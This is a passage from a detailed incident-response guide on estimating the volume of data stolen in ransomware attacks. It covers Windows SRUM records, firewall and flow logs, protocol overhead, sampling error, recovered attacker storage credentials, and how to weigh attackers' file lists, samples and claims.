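The missing last hour is probably the most common of these faults, and it can happen even after a normal shutdown. Magnet Forensics says Windows writes to the database every hour and at shutdown, and keeps newer data in the registry between writes. *Evidence of Execution* reports that Windows 10 removed the registry step, and that the write at shutdown has been unreliable since Windows 10 version 2004. In its tests, which included shutdowns less than ten minutes apart, the records reached the database only after the machine had started again and run until more than 60 minutes had passed since the previous entry.

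Those tests did not include a crash or power cut during a large upload, so the exact loss in such a case is unknown. Investigators can reasonably assume that everything since the last write is gone. If the machine is still running when they arrive, they can disconnect it from the network, copy the memory, and copy the database immediately and again after the next hourly write. A gap of about two hours between the data theft and its detection, as in the Sophos cases, would normally be long enough for Windows to write the last row, provided nobody switched the machine off.

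The same tests suggest that unwritten data can survive a shutdown and reach the database later. An investigator with a disk image could therefore boot a copy of the image in a virtual machine, with no network connection, and let it run for more than an hour, though the missing row may still not appear. Trying this on the original machine would be a mistake, because Windows also deletes old rows when it starts.

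Windows normally keeps rows for about 30 days, though Afonin notes that administrators can change the period. *Evidence of Execution* reports that the database often holds up to 60 days of rows, and Cohen sometimes finds more. These periods are long enough for most ransomware cases, but a machine that has been off for several weeks may lose all rows older than 30 days as soon as someone turns it on. Older versions of the database may survive in disk snapshots if the attackers did not delete them, and the program EseCarve can sometimes recover deleted rows.

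Injected code is harder to deal with than missing rows, because SRUM assigns its traffic to the program it runs in, and a search for known transfer tools would miss it. Huntress mentions a way of stealing data that creates no new process. Suppose Explorer normally sends less than 50 MB an hour on a workstation, then sends 40 GB an hour for three hours one night. The 120 GB total is a good estimate of the volume stolen. But if attackers use a program that already sends a lot, such as the company's cloud backup, a theft of 10 GB could be indistinguishable from the program's normal variation.

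### The rows on server A

The firm's server A runs a desktop edition of Windows, so its database contains network counts. Six consecutive hourly rows show that rclone sent 41, 58, 60, 57, 55 and 47 GB, a total of 318 GB.

The four middle rows average 57.5 GB an hour, or about 128 megabits per second, which looks like a steady upload. At that speed, 41 GB takes about 43 minutes, so rclone probably started about a quarter of an hour after the previous write. If the counts include 3% overhead, the 318 GB of traffic contained about 309 GB of file data.

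The missing last hour creates a larger uncertainty. The 47 GB in the final row could mean that rclone finished about 49 minutes into that hour, so the missing row would have added nothing. But the upload may have slowed slightly and continued, in which case the missing row could have held nearly 60 GB more. SRUM data cannot show which happened, though a trace of when rclone last ran might.

B's disk is unreadable, so the firm has no count of what B sent. The 318 GB may include files from B, because rclone on A could have read a shared folder on B and uploaded its contents. A large number of bytes received on A under System or Explorer during the same six hours would suggest that this happened. To find out what B sent directly to the internet, the firm has to look outside the two servers, starting with the firewall.

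## Reading outbound totals from firewalls and internet providers

An upload from server B must pass through the firm's firewall, or another device that connects the firm to the internet, then through the internet provider's network. Any of these may have counted the bytes, so investigators can get a total even for a machine whose disk they can't read.

Wiping the server does not affect these egress records because they are stored on other devices. Many of those devices also send copies to a separate collector every few minutes. But if the collector runs as a virtual machine on the same hardware as the file servers, the attackers may encrypt it with everything else.

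### What each kind of record counts

Firewall session logs usually give the most detail. A session is one connection between two machines, and its log line shows both addresses, the times and the bytes sent in each direction. *Traffic*, a page in Palo Alto Networks' firewall manual, explains that the byte totals are unknown until the session ends. Firewalls can also log the start of a session, but few companies turn this on because it produces so many lines.

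Routers and switches can produce flow records in formats such as NetFlow and IPFIX. A flow is a series of packets with the same addresses, port numbers and protocol. The device counts the bytes in each flow and exports the count when the flow has been idle for a while or after a set time, so a long upload produces many records. IANA's *IP Flow Information Export (IPFIX) Entities*, the official list of fields, defines the byte count as including IP headers as well as packet contents.

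An interface counter is a running total of the bytes sent out through one network port, whatever their source or destination. According to Observium's *ifHCOutOctets*, the usual counter includes the framing added around each packet, and it can jump when the device restarts. The counter holds only its current value, so a history exists only if monitoring software regularly read and stored it.

The internet provider can count the same traffic at its end of the line. It often reports average speeds, which the investigator has to convert to volumes. For example, 100 megabits per second for six hours is 270 GB. The provider's port receives what the customer sends, so the customer's upload may appear under "in". Some providers also watch for unusual volumes, as Jisc did when it saw 440 GB leave the British Library, according to Professional Security.

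### From a list of destinations to a volume

1. Take the theft window and extend it by several hours at the end, because a firewall may log an upload only when it finishes. Convert all times to UTC.
2. List every outside address that exchanged data with the victim in that period, with the bytes in each direction. One cloud service may use dozens of addresses, so group them by owner.
3. Decide which destinations belong to the theft. If rclone's configuration file survives, it identifies the storage service. Otherwise, Hunters, a security software company, suggests checking which machine sent the data, how much it sent, and whether the organisation normally uses that hosting provider.
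4. Add up the outbound bytes for those destinations.
5. Subtract the normal traffic to the same destinations.
6. Remove the protocol overhead.

Port numbers are little help in step 3. Wirth's *Data Exfiltration Attack Analysis* describes a 2024 intrusion at a manufacturer in which the attackers packed files with WinRAR and tried to send the archives with SCP, a file-copying program, over port 443, which normally carries encrypted web traffic. If the victim has a web proxy, a server that relays its web traffic, the proxy's logs are more useful. Rclone's name appears in its web requests unless the user changes that setting, which Hunters considers uncommon. The name won't appear if rclone used another protocol, such as FTP.

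It is easy to add up the wrong column in step 4, because the right one depends on which machine opened the connection. Palo Alto Networks' *Traffic Log Fields* defines "bytes sent" as the bytes that went from client to server, and the client is the machine that opened the connection. When rclone on a file server uploads to a cloud account, the stolen data is counted under "bytes sent". If the attackers connect from outside and download the files, their computer is the client and the data is counted under "bytes received". The outbound total is therefore the bytes sent in sessions opened from inside plus the bytes received in sessions opened from outside.

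### How much of the total is overhead

Large files normally travel over the internet in packets of up to 1,500 bytes. According to a 2007 discussion on the network operators' mailing list NANOG, a full packet carries 1,448 bytes of data, because the IP header takes 20 bytes, the TCP header another 20 and a timestamp 12. Ethernet then adds 18 bytes of framing, plus a start signal and a pause that together take as long as sending another 20 bytes. The right correction for this overhead depends on how many of these bytes the recorded outbound total includes.

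| What the record counts | Bytes for each full packet | Overhead relative to the data |
|---|---|---|
| IP packets, as in flow records | 1,500 | 52 / 1,448 = 3.6% |
| Ethernet frames, as in interface counters | 1,518 | 70 / 1,448 = 4.8% |
| Everything that takes up time on the line | 1,538 | 90 / 1,448 = 6.2% |

The last row is mainly useful for checking whether a volume is possible. Google Cloud's *Headers and Data and Bitrates* calculates that data can use at most about 94% of an Ethernet line's speed with packets of this size. A 1-gigabit line can upload at most about 423 GB of files in an hour, rather than the 450 GB its full speed would allow.

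The receiving machine also acknowledges roughly every second packet. One estimate in the NANOG discussion, 9%, includes these acknowledgements, but during an upload they travel towards the victim, so they aren't part of the outbound total. Encryption adds only about 0.1%, and few packets need resending on a good line. For a record that counts IP packets, 4% is a reasonable allowance. IPv6, the newer version of the internet protocol, has a header 20 bytes longer, which raises the basic figure from 3.6% to 5.0%.

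Firewall manuals often don't specify whether the byte count includes headers, but an investigator can work it out from the log. A sample line in Fortinet's *Log fields for long-live sessions* shows a computer that received 1.4 MB over the web and sent 205 packets totalling 10,855 bytes, or about 53 bytes each. A computer that is downloading mostly sends acknowledgements that contain no data, only 40 to 52 bytes of IP and TCP headers, so the firewall must have counted those headers. It can't also have counted the 14-byte Ethernet header, because then even the smallest packet would have been 54 bytes.

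To remove 4% overhead, the investigator divides the total by 1.04. Multiplying by 0.96 instead gives a result that is too low by less than 0.2%.

### Sampled flows

Some routers count only a random sample of packets to save memory and processing. Cloudflare's *Recommended sampling rate* mentions rates from 1 packet in 100 to 1 in 4,000, with the lower rates for busier networks.

Let p be the sampling rate, c the number of sampled packets that belong to the upload, and b their combined size in bytes. The estimates for the whole upload are

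packets = c / p and bytes = b / p.

In *Packet Sampling Basics*, Phaal and Panchen derive the error in the packet estimate from the binomial distribution, which describes how often something happens in a fixed number of independent trials. When the upload accounts for a small share of the sampled packets, the standard error is about 1/√c of the estimate, where c is the number of sampled packets from the upload. The error is smaller if the upload accounts for most of the samples and the router's total packet count is exact.

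Differences in packet size add to the error in bytes. Sachs and Raz (2025), in *VPC Flow Logs*, a guide to the flow records in Google's cloud, give a formula that implies a relative standard error of

√((CV² + 1) / c),

where CV is the standard deviation of the packet sizes divided by their mean. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the 95% margin. In a bulk upload nearly every packet is full, so CV is close to zero. Even if CV were 1, the error would be only about 1.4 times as large.

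Suppose a router samples 1 packet in 1,000 and all packets are 1,500 bytes long.

| Size of upload | Packets sent | Expected samples | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 GB | 200 million | 200,000 | 0.22%, or 0.7 GB | 0.44%, or 1.3 GB |
| 3 GB | 2 million | 2,000 | 2.2%, or 0.07 GB | 4.4%, or 0.13 GB |
| 15 MB | 10,000 | 10 | 32%, or 5 MB | 62%, or 9 MB |

Sampling therefore hardly affects the estimate for a large theft, but it makes the estimate for a small theft very uncertain. An upload of a few hundred packets could easily go unsampled.

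Scaling mistakes cause far larger errors. Netdata's *Anti-patterns and pitfalls* warns against reading the unscaled count as real traffic, since 5,000 bytes at 1-in-1,000 sampling represent about 5 million. Someone who made this mistake would report a 300 GB theft as 300 MB. Google's records are already scaled, so multiplying them by 1,000 again would turn 300 GB into 300 TB. To check whether a log's counts are already scaled, an analyst can compare them with a transfer of known size, such as the nightly backup.

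Google's records go through a second stage of sampling if the customer chooses to keep only some of them. This stage discards whole records, each of which can cover many packets, but Sachs and Raz treat it as if it only reduced the number of sampled packets. Their formula therefore probably understates the error when an upload produced only a few large records. If an upload filled 100 records of equal size and the system kept each with a probability of one half, the standard error from this stage alone would be 10%.

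### Long sessions and overflowing counters

An upload that was still running when the firewall lost power, or when someone exported the log, may have no log line, in which case the total omits everything it sent. A search may also miss a finished session, because the log records the session's whole volume at the time it ended. Fortinet's *Long-lived session handling* warns that narrow time searches can leave out long sessions for this reason.

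Fortinet firewalls can instead write interim lines while a session is running, but these are easy to overcount. *Fortigate 6.0.3 Traffic Log Analysis via Syslog Messages* (janderson133, 2018), a question on the company's forum, describes a firewall that logged long sessions every two minutes, with the running total each time. A one-hour session produced more than 30 lines. If an upload runs at a steady speed and the log has n evenly spaced lines, adding them all gives (n + 1)/2 times the true volume. With 30 lines, a 10 GB upload would appear to be 155 GB.

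A Fortinet employee who posts as akushwaha recommends keeping only the last line of each session and adding up the running totals on those lines. The interim lines also have separate fields for the bytes sent since the previous line, which an investigator can add up instead. If the increments for a session add up to less than its final running total, some lines are missing.

Older 32-bit interface counters overflow, returning to zero, after 4.29 GB. *The Interfaces Group MIB* (McCloghrie and Kastenholz, 2000), the standard that defines these counters, gives the time to overflow as 5.7 minutes at 100 megabits per second and 34 seconds at 1 gigabit per second. Monitoring software that reads the counter every five minutes would miss most of the overflows on a full 1-gigabit line, and its total would be 4.29 GB too low for each one missed. The standard also defines 64-bit counters, which would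 take almost five years to overflow even at 1,000 gigabits per second.

Flow records can have the same problem. BugZero, a site that lists software defects, describes one in Cisco equipment set to use short byte counters. If a flow passes 4 GB before the device exports its record, the earlier bytes are lost. If one connection uploads at 128 megabits per second, about the speed seen on server A, and the router exports a record every half hour, the connection sends 28.8 GB between records. The counter overflows six times, and the record shows only about 3 GB. Several records just below 4 GB, or a volume far lower than the session's packet count would suggest, are reasons to look for this defect.

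Flow records can also get lost on the way to the collector, because routers usually send them by a method that doesn't resend lost packets. *Flow Monitoring Explained*, by Hofstede, Čeleda and colleagues, cautions that losses in flow data can go unnoticed. In newer formats, the exported records or packets are numbered, so a gap in the numbers shows that some are missing, but not how large the missing flows were.

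A complete set of unsampled records can be very accurate. Kögel's *Characterization of accuracy problems in NetFlow data and approaches to handle them* compares five days of packets captured between two European cities with flow records from three devices. One device's packet counts matched the capture, but it rounded small byte counts up to 46 bytes. This would inflate the count for tiny packets but barely affect a large upload.

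### Traffic that the records miss

If a firewall keeps its logs only briefly, all record of a theft can be gone before anyone checks. *Australian Information Commissioner v Australian Clinical Labs Limited (No 2)* (Federal Court of Australia, 2025) describes a ransomware attack in February 2022 on Medlab, a pathology business that Australian Clinical Labs had just bought. Medlab's firewalls kept only one hour of logs. The consultants looked at a single firewall log, about four hours after the ransom note was first downloaded, so it contained nothing from before the note. They monitored three of at least 127 affected computers, found no sign of theft and closed the case. By mid-June the attackers had published 86 GB of Medlab's data. The court ordered Australian Clinical Labs to pay A$5.8 million, including A$800,000 for the inadequate assessment.

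A log that shows no theft is evidence only for the hours and traffic it covers. Some firewalls record only blocked connections, or only inbound ones. ITPro's *Hacked law firm 'didn't think it was a data breach'* reports that DPP Law, a British firm, concluded from its logs that no data had left, although its firewall did not record outbound flows. An investigator can check whether a log captures uploads by looking for a known one, such as last week's cloud backup. If the backup is missing, the log can't show that no data was stolen.

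Data can also leave by another route, such as a second internet line, a mobile hotspot or a branch office with its own connection. In the intrusion that Wirth describes, the attackers bypassed the firewall with an encrypted tunnel from a Linux server to their own machine. The firewall's total would have missed any data sent through the tunnel. The provider's count for each line is the best check, but it can't include data that left through a different provider.

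Most firewalls use address translation, which replaces the inside addresses of all a firm's machines with one shared outside address. A record made outside the firewall therefore has the correct total but can't show which machine sent the data. Fortinet's sample line gives both the inside and the outside address, so a firewall log like that can separate the machines. If only part of the firewall log survives, investigators may be able to match it to the provider's record by times and port numbers.

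Address translation also makes duplicates harder to recognise. Two routers on the same path may each export a record of the same upload, one with the inside address and the other with the outside address. Adding these records together counts the upload twice. To avoid this, the investigator should choose one measuring point for each internet line and use the others only for comparison.

### Uploads hidden in normal cloud traffic

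The investigator has almost no normal traffic to subtract if attackers upload to a service that the victim has never used. But if the attackers choose a service that the victim's staff use all day, the stolen data and the ordinary traffic go to the same addresses, so the investigator has to estimate how much the victim would have sent without the theft.

The best comparison is the same hours on the same kind of day in earlier weeks, before the attackers got in. Let T be the total in the theft window, m the average for n comparable periods, and s the standard deviation of those periods. The estimated excess is T − m, and its standard error is

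s × √(1 + 1/n).

The 1 under the root reflects how much a single night varies, and 1/n reflects the uncertainty in the average. Suppose a company sent 90 GB to its usual cloud service on the night of the theft, after averaging 40 GB over ten earlier nights with a standard deviation of 12 GB. The excess is 50 GB, with a standard error of 12.6 GB. With only ten nights of data, the 95% margin is about 28 GB either way, so the theft could plausibly be from 22 to 78 GB.

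Subtracting a normal night's traffic can make the theft look too small if the attack disrupted work and staff uploaded less than usual, or too large if an unusually large backup ran that night. Subtracting separately for each machine usually helps, because the traffic from a file server that normally sends 1 GB a night to a cloud service varies much less than the whole company's. The subtraction should also come before the correction for overhead, since normal traffic contains overhead too.

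### The firewall total at the firm

The firewall log at the firm with servers A and B shows that 467 GB went to one outside address during the theft window. About 2 GB of that is normal traffic, which leaves 465 GB. Dividing by 1.04 to remove the overhead gives about 447 GB of file data. If the attackers compressed the files, the originals were larger than this.

Doubling the normal traffic would lower the result by only 2 GB. The overhead matters slightly more, since a value between 3% and 6% would put the result between 439 and 451 GB. The true figure could be lower if rclone had to resend files after failed uploads, or higher if a session never closed in the log.

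The 447 GB is a total for the firm, so it doesn't by itself show how much came from B. But the firm now has the address that received the data, and the company that runs the service at that address may still have the files.

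## Using the attackers' storage, file lists, samples and claims

The firewall log can show the address that received the stolen files, and sometimes the files are still stored there. An investigator who obtains them can count them instead of estimating. Otherwise the victim has to rely on what the attackers choose to reveal, which may be a list of file names, some sample documents, or only a volume claimed on a leak site.

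### How the settings lead to the stolen copy

The INC ransomware group uses Restic, a backup program, to steal data. A Restic script, like rclone's configuration file, can contain the destination and login for an upload. The scripts that investigators recovered from INC attacks contain four useful items.

| Item in the script | Use to an investigator |
|---|---|
| Access key ID | Tells the storage provider which account received the data |
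| Secret access key | Works with the key ID like a password for the account |
| Repository address | Names the provider and the storage area set aside for this victim |
| Repository password | Decrypts the stolen files |

Restic encrypts files before they leave the victim's network, so without the repository password a provider sees only encrypted objects with meaningless names. The provider could still report their number, sizes and arrival times, which gives a volume but no list of files. That volume is probably below the source bytes, since Restic stores repeated data only once. With the password, an investigator can list the repository's snapshots, which show the time, source machine and folders of each copy. The investigator can then add up the file sizes to get the source bytes, counting a file that appears in several snapshots only once.

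Cyber Centaurs, an incident response company, found such a script in early 2026 or shortly before, while investigating an INC attack on an American company. The attackers hadn't used Restic to steal that company's data, but the script still had its keys and password. The investigators suspected that the group used the same storage for many victims and kept it after negotiations ended. They wrote a program that tried repository names based on earlier Restic traces and requested only the list of snapshots from each repository. The repositories held data from 12 other American companies, all victims of separate INC attacks and none of them clients of Cyber Centaurs.

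In February 2026, Huntress saw the same method in two more attacks, 16 days apart. Both scripts used the same access keys for Wasabi, a cloud storage company, and the same repository password, "password". Each repository address referred to the victim. A provider that looks up one of these keys may find several victims' data in the same account. This is useful to the other victims, but it makes the account's total size a poor measure of any one theft. If the upload in the second attack succeeded, the snapshot in the repository would show what was on new.txt, the missing file list.

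### Going through the provider or the police

An investigator with working keys could log in to the attackers' storage. Cyber Centaurs did roughly that. It decrypted the 12 companies' data and secured a copy, then worked with law enforcement to confirm the owners. The company calls this "forensic enumeration, not intrusion", but a prosecutor might disagree. Computer misuse laws generally forbid entering someone else's account without permission, and finding the password in a criminal's script does not clearly count as permission. The account may also contain third parties' confidential data, as this one did.

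Asking the provider also has practical advantages. A login from an unfamiliar address can alert the attackers, who can then delete everything, but the provider can freeze the account first. It may also have records of uploads, deletions and downloads that the victim can't see by logging in.

The victim should ask the provider to preserve the data as well as suspend the account. In *The Difficulties and Dubiousness of Darkweb Data Leaks Sites*, written for the threat analyst group Curated Intel, BushidoToken mentions a theory that some attackers lose their only copy when a file-sharing service suspends them. That would be good for the victim, but if the provider also deletes the files, nobody can count them.

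A lawsuit is one way to get the data. *Cloud Vendor Returns Stolen Hospital Data* (McGee, 2024) describes how a group of hospitals and clinics in northern New York recovered their files after LockBit attacked them in August 2023. In November they sued the unknown attackers as "John Doe and Jane Doe". They didn't expect an answer, but the lawsuit gave them a way to subpoena Wasabi, where LockBit had stored the files. Wasabi voluntarily handed over a copy by mid-January. Becker's, in *North Country Orthopaedic Group files lawsuit against unidentified cyberhackers*, adds that the hospitals had also asked the court to order the return of all the data and the destruction of any copies.

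Police can also ask for data held abroad. The Conti group attacked the HSE, Ireland's public health service, in May 2021. According to The Irish Times' *Garda specialists tracked stolen HSE data to commercial server in US*, Irish police traced the stolen data through servers in several parts of the world to a rented web server in the United States. They asked the US Department of Justice for it under a mutual legal assistance treaty, an agreement between countries to share evidence, and an American court approved the request. Newstalk reported that the HSE received its copy on 17 December, seven months after the attack.

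Police sometimes seize the storage during another investigation. In autumn 2026, authorities from nine countries shut down KillSec, a group that Eurojust's *Teenagers suspected of leading ransomware group arrested during international operation* links to almost 1,000 attacks. eSecurity Planet's *Police Take Down KillSec Ransomware Network Tied to 1,000 Suspected Attacks* (2026) reports that police took both servers and stolen data, and WinFuture's *Erfolg für deutsche Ermittler* (2026) reports that they secured 110 terabytes. That works out to about 110 GB per attack, but this is only a rough indication, because the seized data may include much that KillSec didn't steal, and the group may have deleted or moved some of what it stole. A past KillSec victim would do better to ask the police whether they have its files.

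None of these routes is fast enough for a 72-hour report to a regulator, but they can still help to notify the right people, which takes longer. The HSE had to examine tens of thousands of documents and began writing to the people affected in November 2022, 11 months after it received the copy.

### What a direct count settles

A recovered copy of the stolen data gives the names, sizes and contents of the files without correction for overhead or compression. The victim can also use it in place of the candidate set for the files it contains, instead of assuming that the attackers took everything their settings matched.

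A count of the files in the attackers' account is still only a minimum for the whole theft. The attackers may have deleted some files before the provider froze the account, or uploaded others to a second account. One Cyber Centaurs client was in this position, because the attackers did not use Restic to take its data. The count is close to complete only if it roughly agrees with an independent total, such as the firewall's.

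The hospitals' lawyer, David Hoffman, told McGee that the hospitals wanted to know what had left their own systems and what had then left Wasabi's. The stored files show what left the hospitals. Finding out what left Wasabi requires the provider's download records, which can't show what happened to a file after someone downloaded it. Irish security sources warned The Irish Times that the criminals still had copies of the HSE data.

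Investigators can also use a recovered copy to check the attackers' figure. Heimdal Security reports that Conti claimed 700 GB from the HSE. The HSE's public account describes the recovered material as tens of thousands of documents and gives no size. To total 700 GB, 10,000 documents would have to average 70 MB each, and 100,000 would have to average 7 MB. Those sizes are large for letters and spreadsheets but ordinary for medical scans. The HSE may also have counted only the documents that needed review. The public figures are therefore not enough to confirm or refute Conti's claim.

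### File lists without the files

During negotiations, attackers often send a file tree, a list of the folders and files they say they have stolen. The list can run to hundreds of thousands of lines, but its length doesn't show that any files were copied, because a single Windows command, `dir /s`, produces such a list from the victim's own server, complete with sizes and dates. Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues (2023), in *Deception in Double Extortion Ransomware Attacks*, consider a file tree weak proof for this reason.

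An investigator can still test whether the list describes the attackers' storage or just the victim's server:

- **Excluded files.** If the recovered rclone settings skip databases but the list includes them, the list probably came from the server, or the attackers also used another tool.
- **Dates.** A list that includes a file saved at 01:40 and another that staff deleted at 03:10 describes the server between those times. If the copying began only at 04:00, the attackers made the list while looking around.
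- **Gaps.** An interrupted upload leaves out files that the tool had not reached. If the list has the same kind of gaps, it probably describes a real copy, because someone faking a list has no reason to create them.
- **Archive sizes.** Some lists name the staging archives and their compressed sizes. A total close to the firewall's count for the same night would be hard to invent.

A file list that perfectly matches the candidate set is less convincing than it looks, because a bluffing attacker could produce the same list with `rclone lsl`.

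Meurs and colleagues describe six negotiations from Dutch police and incident response records. In two, the attackers sent the victim a list of files. One victim saw archives on the list that appeared to contain customer data and paid to prevent publication, although it had backups. The other decided the listed files were unimportant and refused to pay. The group then published them, which showed that the list was genuine.

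The other four victims received only threats and doubted them. The group published nothing in any of these cases, which the researchers took as a sign that the victims were probably right. But two of the four paid because their backups were inadequate, so the attackers had no reason to publish. Only the two who refused to pay tested the threat, and even in their cases the lack of publication is weak evidence, because police told the researchers that some groups publish only large victims' data to protect their reputation.

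### Tracing sample files to a server

A sample is better proof of theft than a file list because it includes the files' contents. If a confidential contract appears in a negotiation chat, somebody copied that contract. The next step is to find out where it came from.

1. Compute a hash, a short value derived from a file's contents, for every sample file and for every file in the backups of every server. Identical files have identical hashes, even if someone has renamed them.
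2. Record the server and folder of each match, and whether other copies exist. A staff handbook stored on two servers can't show which one the attackers reached.
3. Search by name for files without a match. They may have changed since the backup, or they may come from an email account, a laptop or a supplier.
4. Check whether the files appeared in an earlier leak. Bitdefender's *Claimed Twice* (2026) recommends this when a second group claims the same victim, since familiar files usually mean that someone is reusing old data.

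The matching version can also narrow the theft window. If the sample contains a spreadsheet that includes a change made at 17:20, the attackers copied it after that time.

Screenshots are weaker evidence of theft than files. Investigators told BushidoToken about several cases in which attackers insisted they had stolen data, but the investigators found no evidence of it. The attackers posted screenshots of systems they had entered, then leaked nothing when the victim didn't pay. A screenshot of a folder is evidence that the attackers had access to it. A screenshot of an open document shows that its contents were exposed, but not that the attackers took anything else.

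An attacker can copy 20 documents by hand in a few minutes, so a sample of real files doesn't prove that much more was stolen. To estimate how much more the attackers have, an investigator would need to know how the attackers chose the sample.

### What a random sample would show

Suppose every file in the sample comes from server A, and the victim wants to know whether the attackers could also have taken files from elsewhere. Let p be the share of stolen files that come from outside A. If the attackers picked n files at random from a large number, the chance that all of them come from A is

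(1 − p)ⁿ.

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If all 200 sampled files are from A, at most about 1.5% of the stolen files came from elsewhere. The approximation is good for samples of 50 or more. For 10 files, it gives 30%, but the exact bound is 26%.

This bound applies to the number of files, and a small share of the files can hold much of the data. If the attackers stole 100,000 files, 1.5% is 1,500 files. If each is a 200 MB database export, they total 300 GB, which may be more than all the other stolen files combined.

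### Why it fails when attackers choose

Attackers choose samples to frighten the victim, not at random. They might search the stolen data for "passport" and send what they find. If half of the stolen files came from server B, which holds only engineering drawings, all 200 sample files could still come from server A. The formula would then put B's share below 1.5% when it was really 50%.

A simple adjustment shows how sensitive the bound is. Let w be the chance that the attackers pick a given outside file, relative to a file from A. If w is 0.1, they are ten times as likely to pick a file from A. The formula then bounds the outside share of the sample, q, and the outside share of the theft is

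p = q / (w + q(1 − w)).

| How likely attackers are to pick an outside file, relative to one from A | 95% upper bound on the outside share after 200 files from A |
|---|---|
| Equally likely (w = 1) | 1.5% |
| One tenth as likely (w = 0.1) | 13% |
| One hundredth as likely (w = 0.01) | 60% |
| Never (w = 0) | No bound |

Nobody outside the group knows w. A bigger sample doesn't solve the problem, because if the attackers pick files only from A, even a million of them would give no information about B. The same applies to the first part of a leak, which a group may have chosen for its effect.

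The victim can avoid some of this by choosing the files itself. If the attackers have sent a file list, the victim can pick entries from it with a random number generator and ask for those files. Attackers who have only the list can't send the files unless they still have access to the network. If the attackers deliver all n files, the same formula bounds the share of the listed files that they don't have. But they may agree to send only a few. After three deliveries, the bound is 63%, so the victim can conclude only that the attackers probably hold at least 37% of the listed files. The test doesn't cover files that aren't on the list.

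### Why attackers send proof they don't have

The models by Meurs and colleagues help explain when to believe an attacker's evidence. In the 2023 model, an attacker tries to steal data and succeeds with a probability α that both sides know. The attacker then chooses a ransom and decides whether to send proof, such as a file tree. Proof costs him kD if he has the data and a higher amount, kN, if he has to fake it. As before, V is the victim's cost of recovering without the key, T the damage from a leak and L the cost of paying.

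If faking proof costs more than T, and V is greater than L, only attackers who have the data send proof. The victim can believe it and would pay up to V + T − L. If faking proof costs less than αT, where α is the victim's initial estimate of the probability of theft, attackers without the data send proof too. The victim then learns nothing from it and would pay up to V + αT − L.

The paper sets α at 0.6, T and L at 10, and V at 20, in arbitrary units. An attacker known to have no data could then demand just under 10, and one who could prove the theft could demand just under 20. When the victim can't tell them apart, both can demand about 16. An attacker without data gains about 6 by bluffing, minus the cost of the fake, while a real thief gets about 4 less than if he could prove the theft. The bluffer therefore has a reason to exaggerate, and the real thief has a reason to offer evidence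 that a bluffer couldn't produce, such as files that the victim picks.

These values are partly judgement. The 0.6, for example, is a compromise below industry estimates of up to 80%, which include thefts of worthless data. But the case files contain every combination the model allows, including attackers who claimed a theft that probably hadn't happened and attackers who kept quiet about one that probably had. These cases are uncertain because the researchers could not tell whether data was stolen in 50.4% of their 452 attacks, even after checking whether it later appeared on a leak site.

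The later model by Meurs and colleagues also assumes that the attacker doesn't know how damaging the files are to the victim. Proof can then backfire by letting the victim work out that the files are harmless, as in the negotiation where the victim read the list and refused to pay.

In one of the paper's examples, the victim already thinks theft is 90% likely, and a leak of harmless files would cost 1 unit. The attacker's best ransom is one that even a victim with harmless files would pay. Real proof removes the remaining 10% of doubt, so it raises that ransom by only 0.1. If preparing the proof costs more than this, a real thief gains nothing by sending it. But if every other attacker sends proof, the victim assumes that an attacker who sends none has no data, and a real thief loses 0.9 by staying silent. Either practice can persist, so an investigator who draws a conclusion from a missing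 sample needs to know whether that group usually sends one.

Both models treat theft as something that either happened or didn't. The same reasoning suggests even less trust in a claimed volume, because an attacker who has 40 GB can just as easily claim 400 GB. The main deterrent is the risk that someone will compare the claim with the published files.

### True, invented and recycled claims

A group that attacks many victims also benefits from being believed. In the 2023 model, a reputation for stealing data raises α, and therefore the ransom, in every later attack. Incident response companies also treat reputation as evidence. One report that the paper quotes found no trace of theft but noted that the group was well known for it. Reputation is a reasonable basis for initially assuming theft, but the reasoning can become circular if analysts then count the case as another theft by that group.

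Some claims are clearly true. The INC repositories contained real victims' data, and the HSE's files were found on the server in the United States. Leak sites that publish everything make it possible to compare claimed and actual volumes properly.

Other claims are fabricated. A group called 0APT appeared in early 2026 and listed 91 victims within 48 hours, then 458 more the following month. In April a rival group, KryBit, broke into 0APT's systems and leaked the logs, which, according to Bitdefender, proved the claims were false. 0APT ran its leak site from a mobile phone, and its download links sent random data, so the size of a download was no evidence of how much had been stolen. Random data is easy to identify because it has no recognisable file headers and no archive program can open it. A password-protected archive also looks random inside, but usually has a normal header.

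Attackers can also attribute real data to the wrong victim, by mistake or deliberately. After police disrupted LockBit in 2024, the group said it had stolen data from the US Federal Reserve. The files were from Evolve Bank. A sample would have passed a test for genuine bank records, but matching the files against the Federal Reserve's own systems would have shown that the claim was false.

Recycled claims can inflate totals by counting the same theft twice. Between January and June 2026, Bitdefender collected 49 cases in which two groups had claimed the same victim, with a median of 12 days between the claims. Bitdefender selected only duplicates, so the cases don't show how common the practice is. Some were probably separate attacks. In others, two groups worked together, or a partner the first group hadn't paid took the data to another group. This reportedly happened to Change Healthcare,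 whose data reappeared with RansomHub after the company had paid the first group. If two groups each claim 300 GB of the same files, the total stolen is still 300 GB. Identical files in both groups' samples suggest one theft. If the second group's sample includes files created after the first attack, there must have been a second theft.

False claims can also distort totals. Bitdefender counted 3,014 victims on leak sites in the first quarter of 2026, about 15% more than a year earlier. Excluding the victims 0APT invented, the count was 2,465, about 6% lower than a year earlier.

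Even if a group reports its figure honestly, the total may include duplicate files copied from two servers, and the group may not say whether it measured archives or unpacked files. An investigator can reasonably use the claim to decide where to look next, but shouldn't raise an estimate because of it unless another record supports the claim.

### What the attackers sent the firm

The firm with servers A and B receives 200 sample files from the attackers. It matches them against its backups and finds that 190 come from A and 10 from B, with no copies of those 10 on A. This proves that data from B was stolen, which neither the firewall total nor the byte count on A could establish. The samples don't show whether the files from B left through A or directly from B.

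If the sample were random, the estimate of B's share of the stolen files would be 5%, with a 95% range of roughly 2% to 9%. But the attackers chose the files, and B may hold fewer documents that look alarming, so the firm can't use that percentage as B's share of the files, let alone of the volume.

The group claims to have 700 GB, which is 180 GB more than the files selected by the recovered rclone settings. The attackers may have used a second tool, copied other folders or made the number up. The claim alone doesn't justify raising the estimate, but the firm has reason to search again for other transfer programs and destinations.

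## Combining the records into one range

The firm with servers A and B now has four figures for the same theft. Server A sent 318 GB, about 447 GB went through the firewall, the recovered rclone settings select 520 GB, and the attackers claim 700 GB. The average, 496 GB, is meaningless because each figure measures something different. Before combining the figures, the firm has to convert the traffic into source bytes, the unit of the candidate set.

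### From wire bytes to source bytes

Let W be the wire bytes sent to the attackers' address, N the normal traffic to that address in the same period, and h the protocol overhead as a share of the data. Let r be the compression ratio, the original size of the files divided by their compressed size. The source bytes are then

S = (W − N) / (1 + h) × r.

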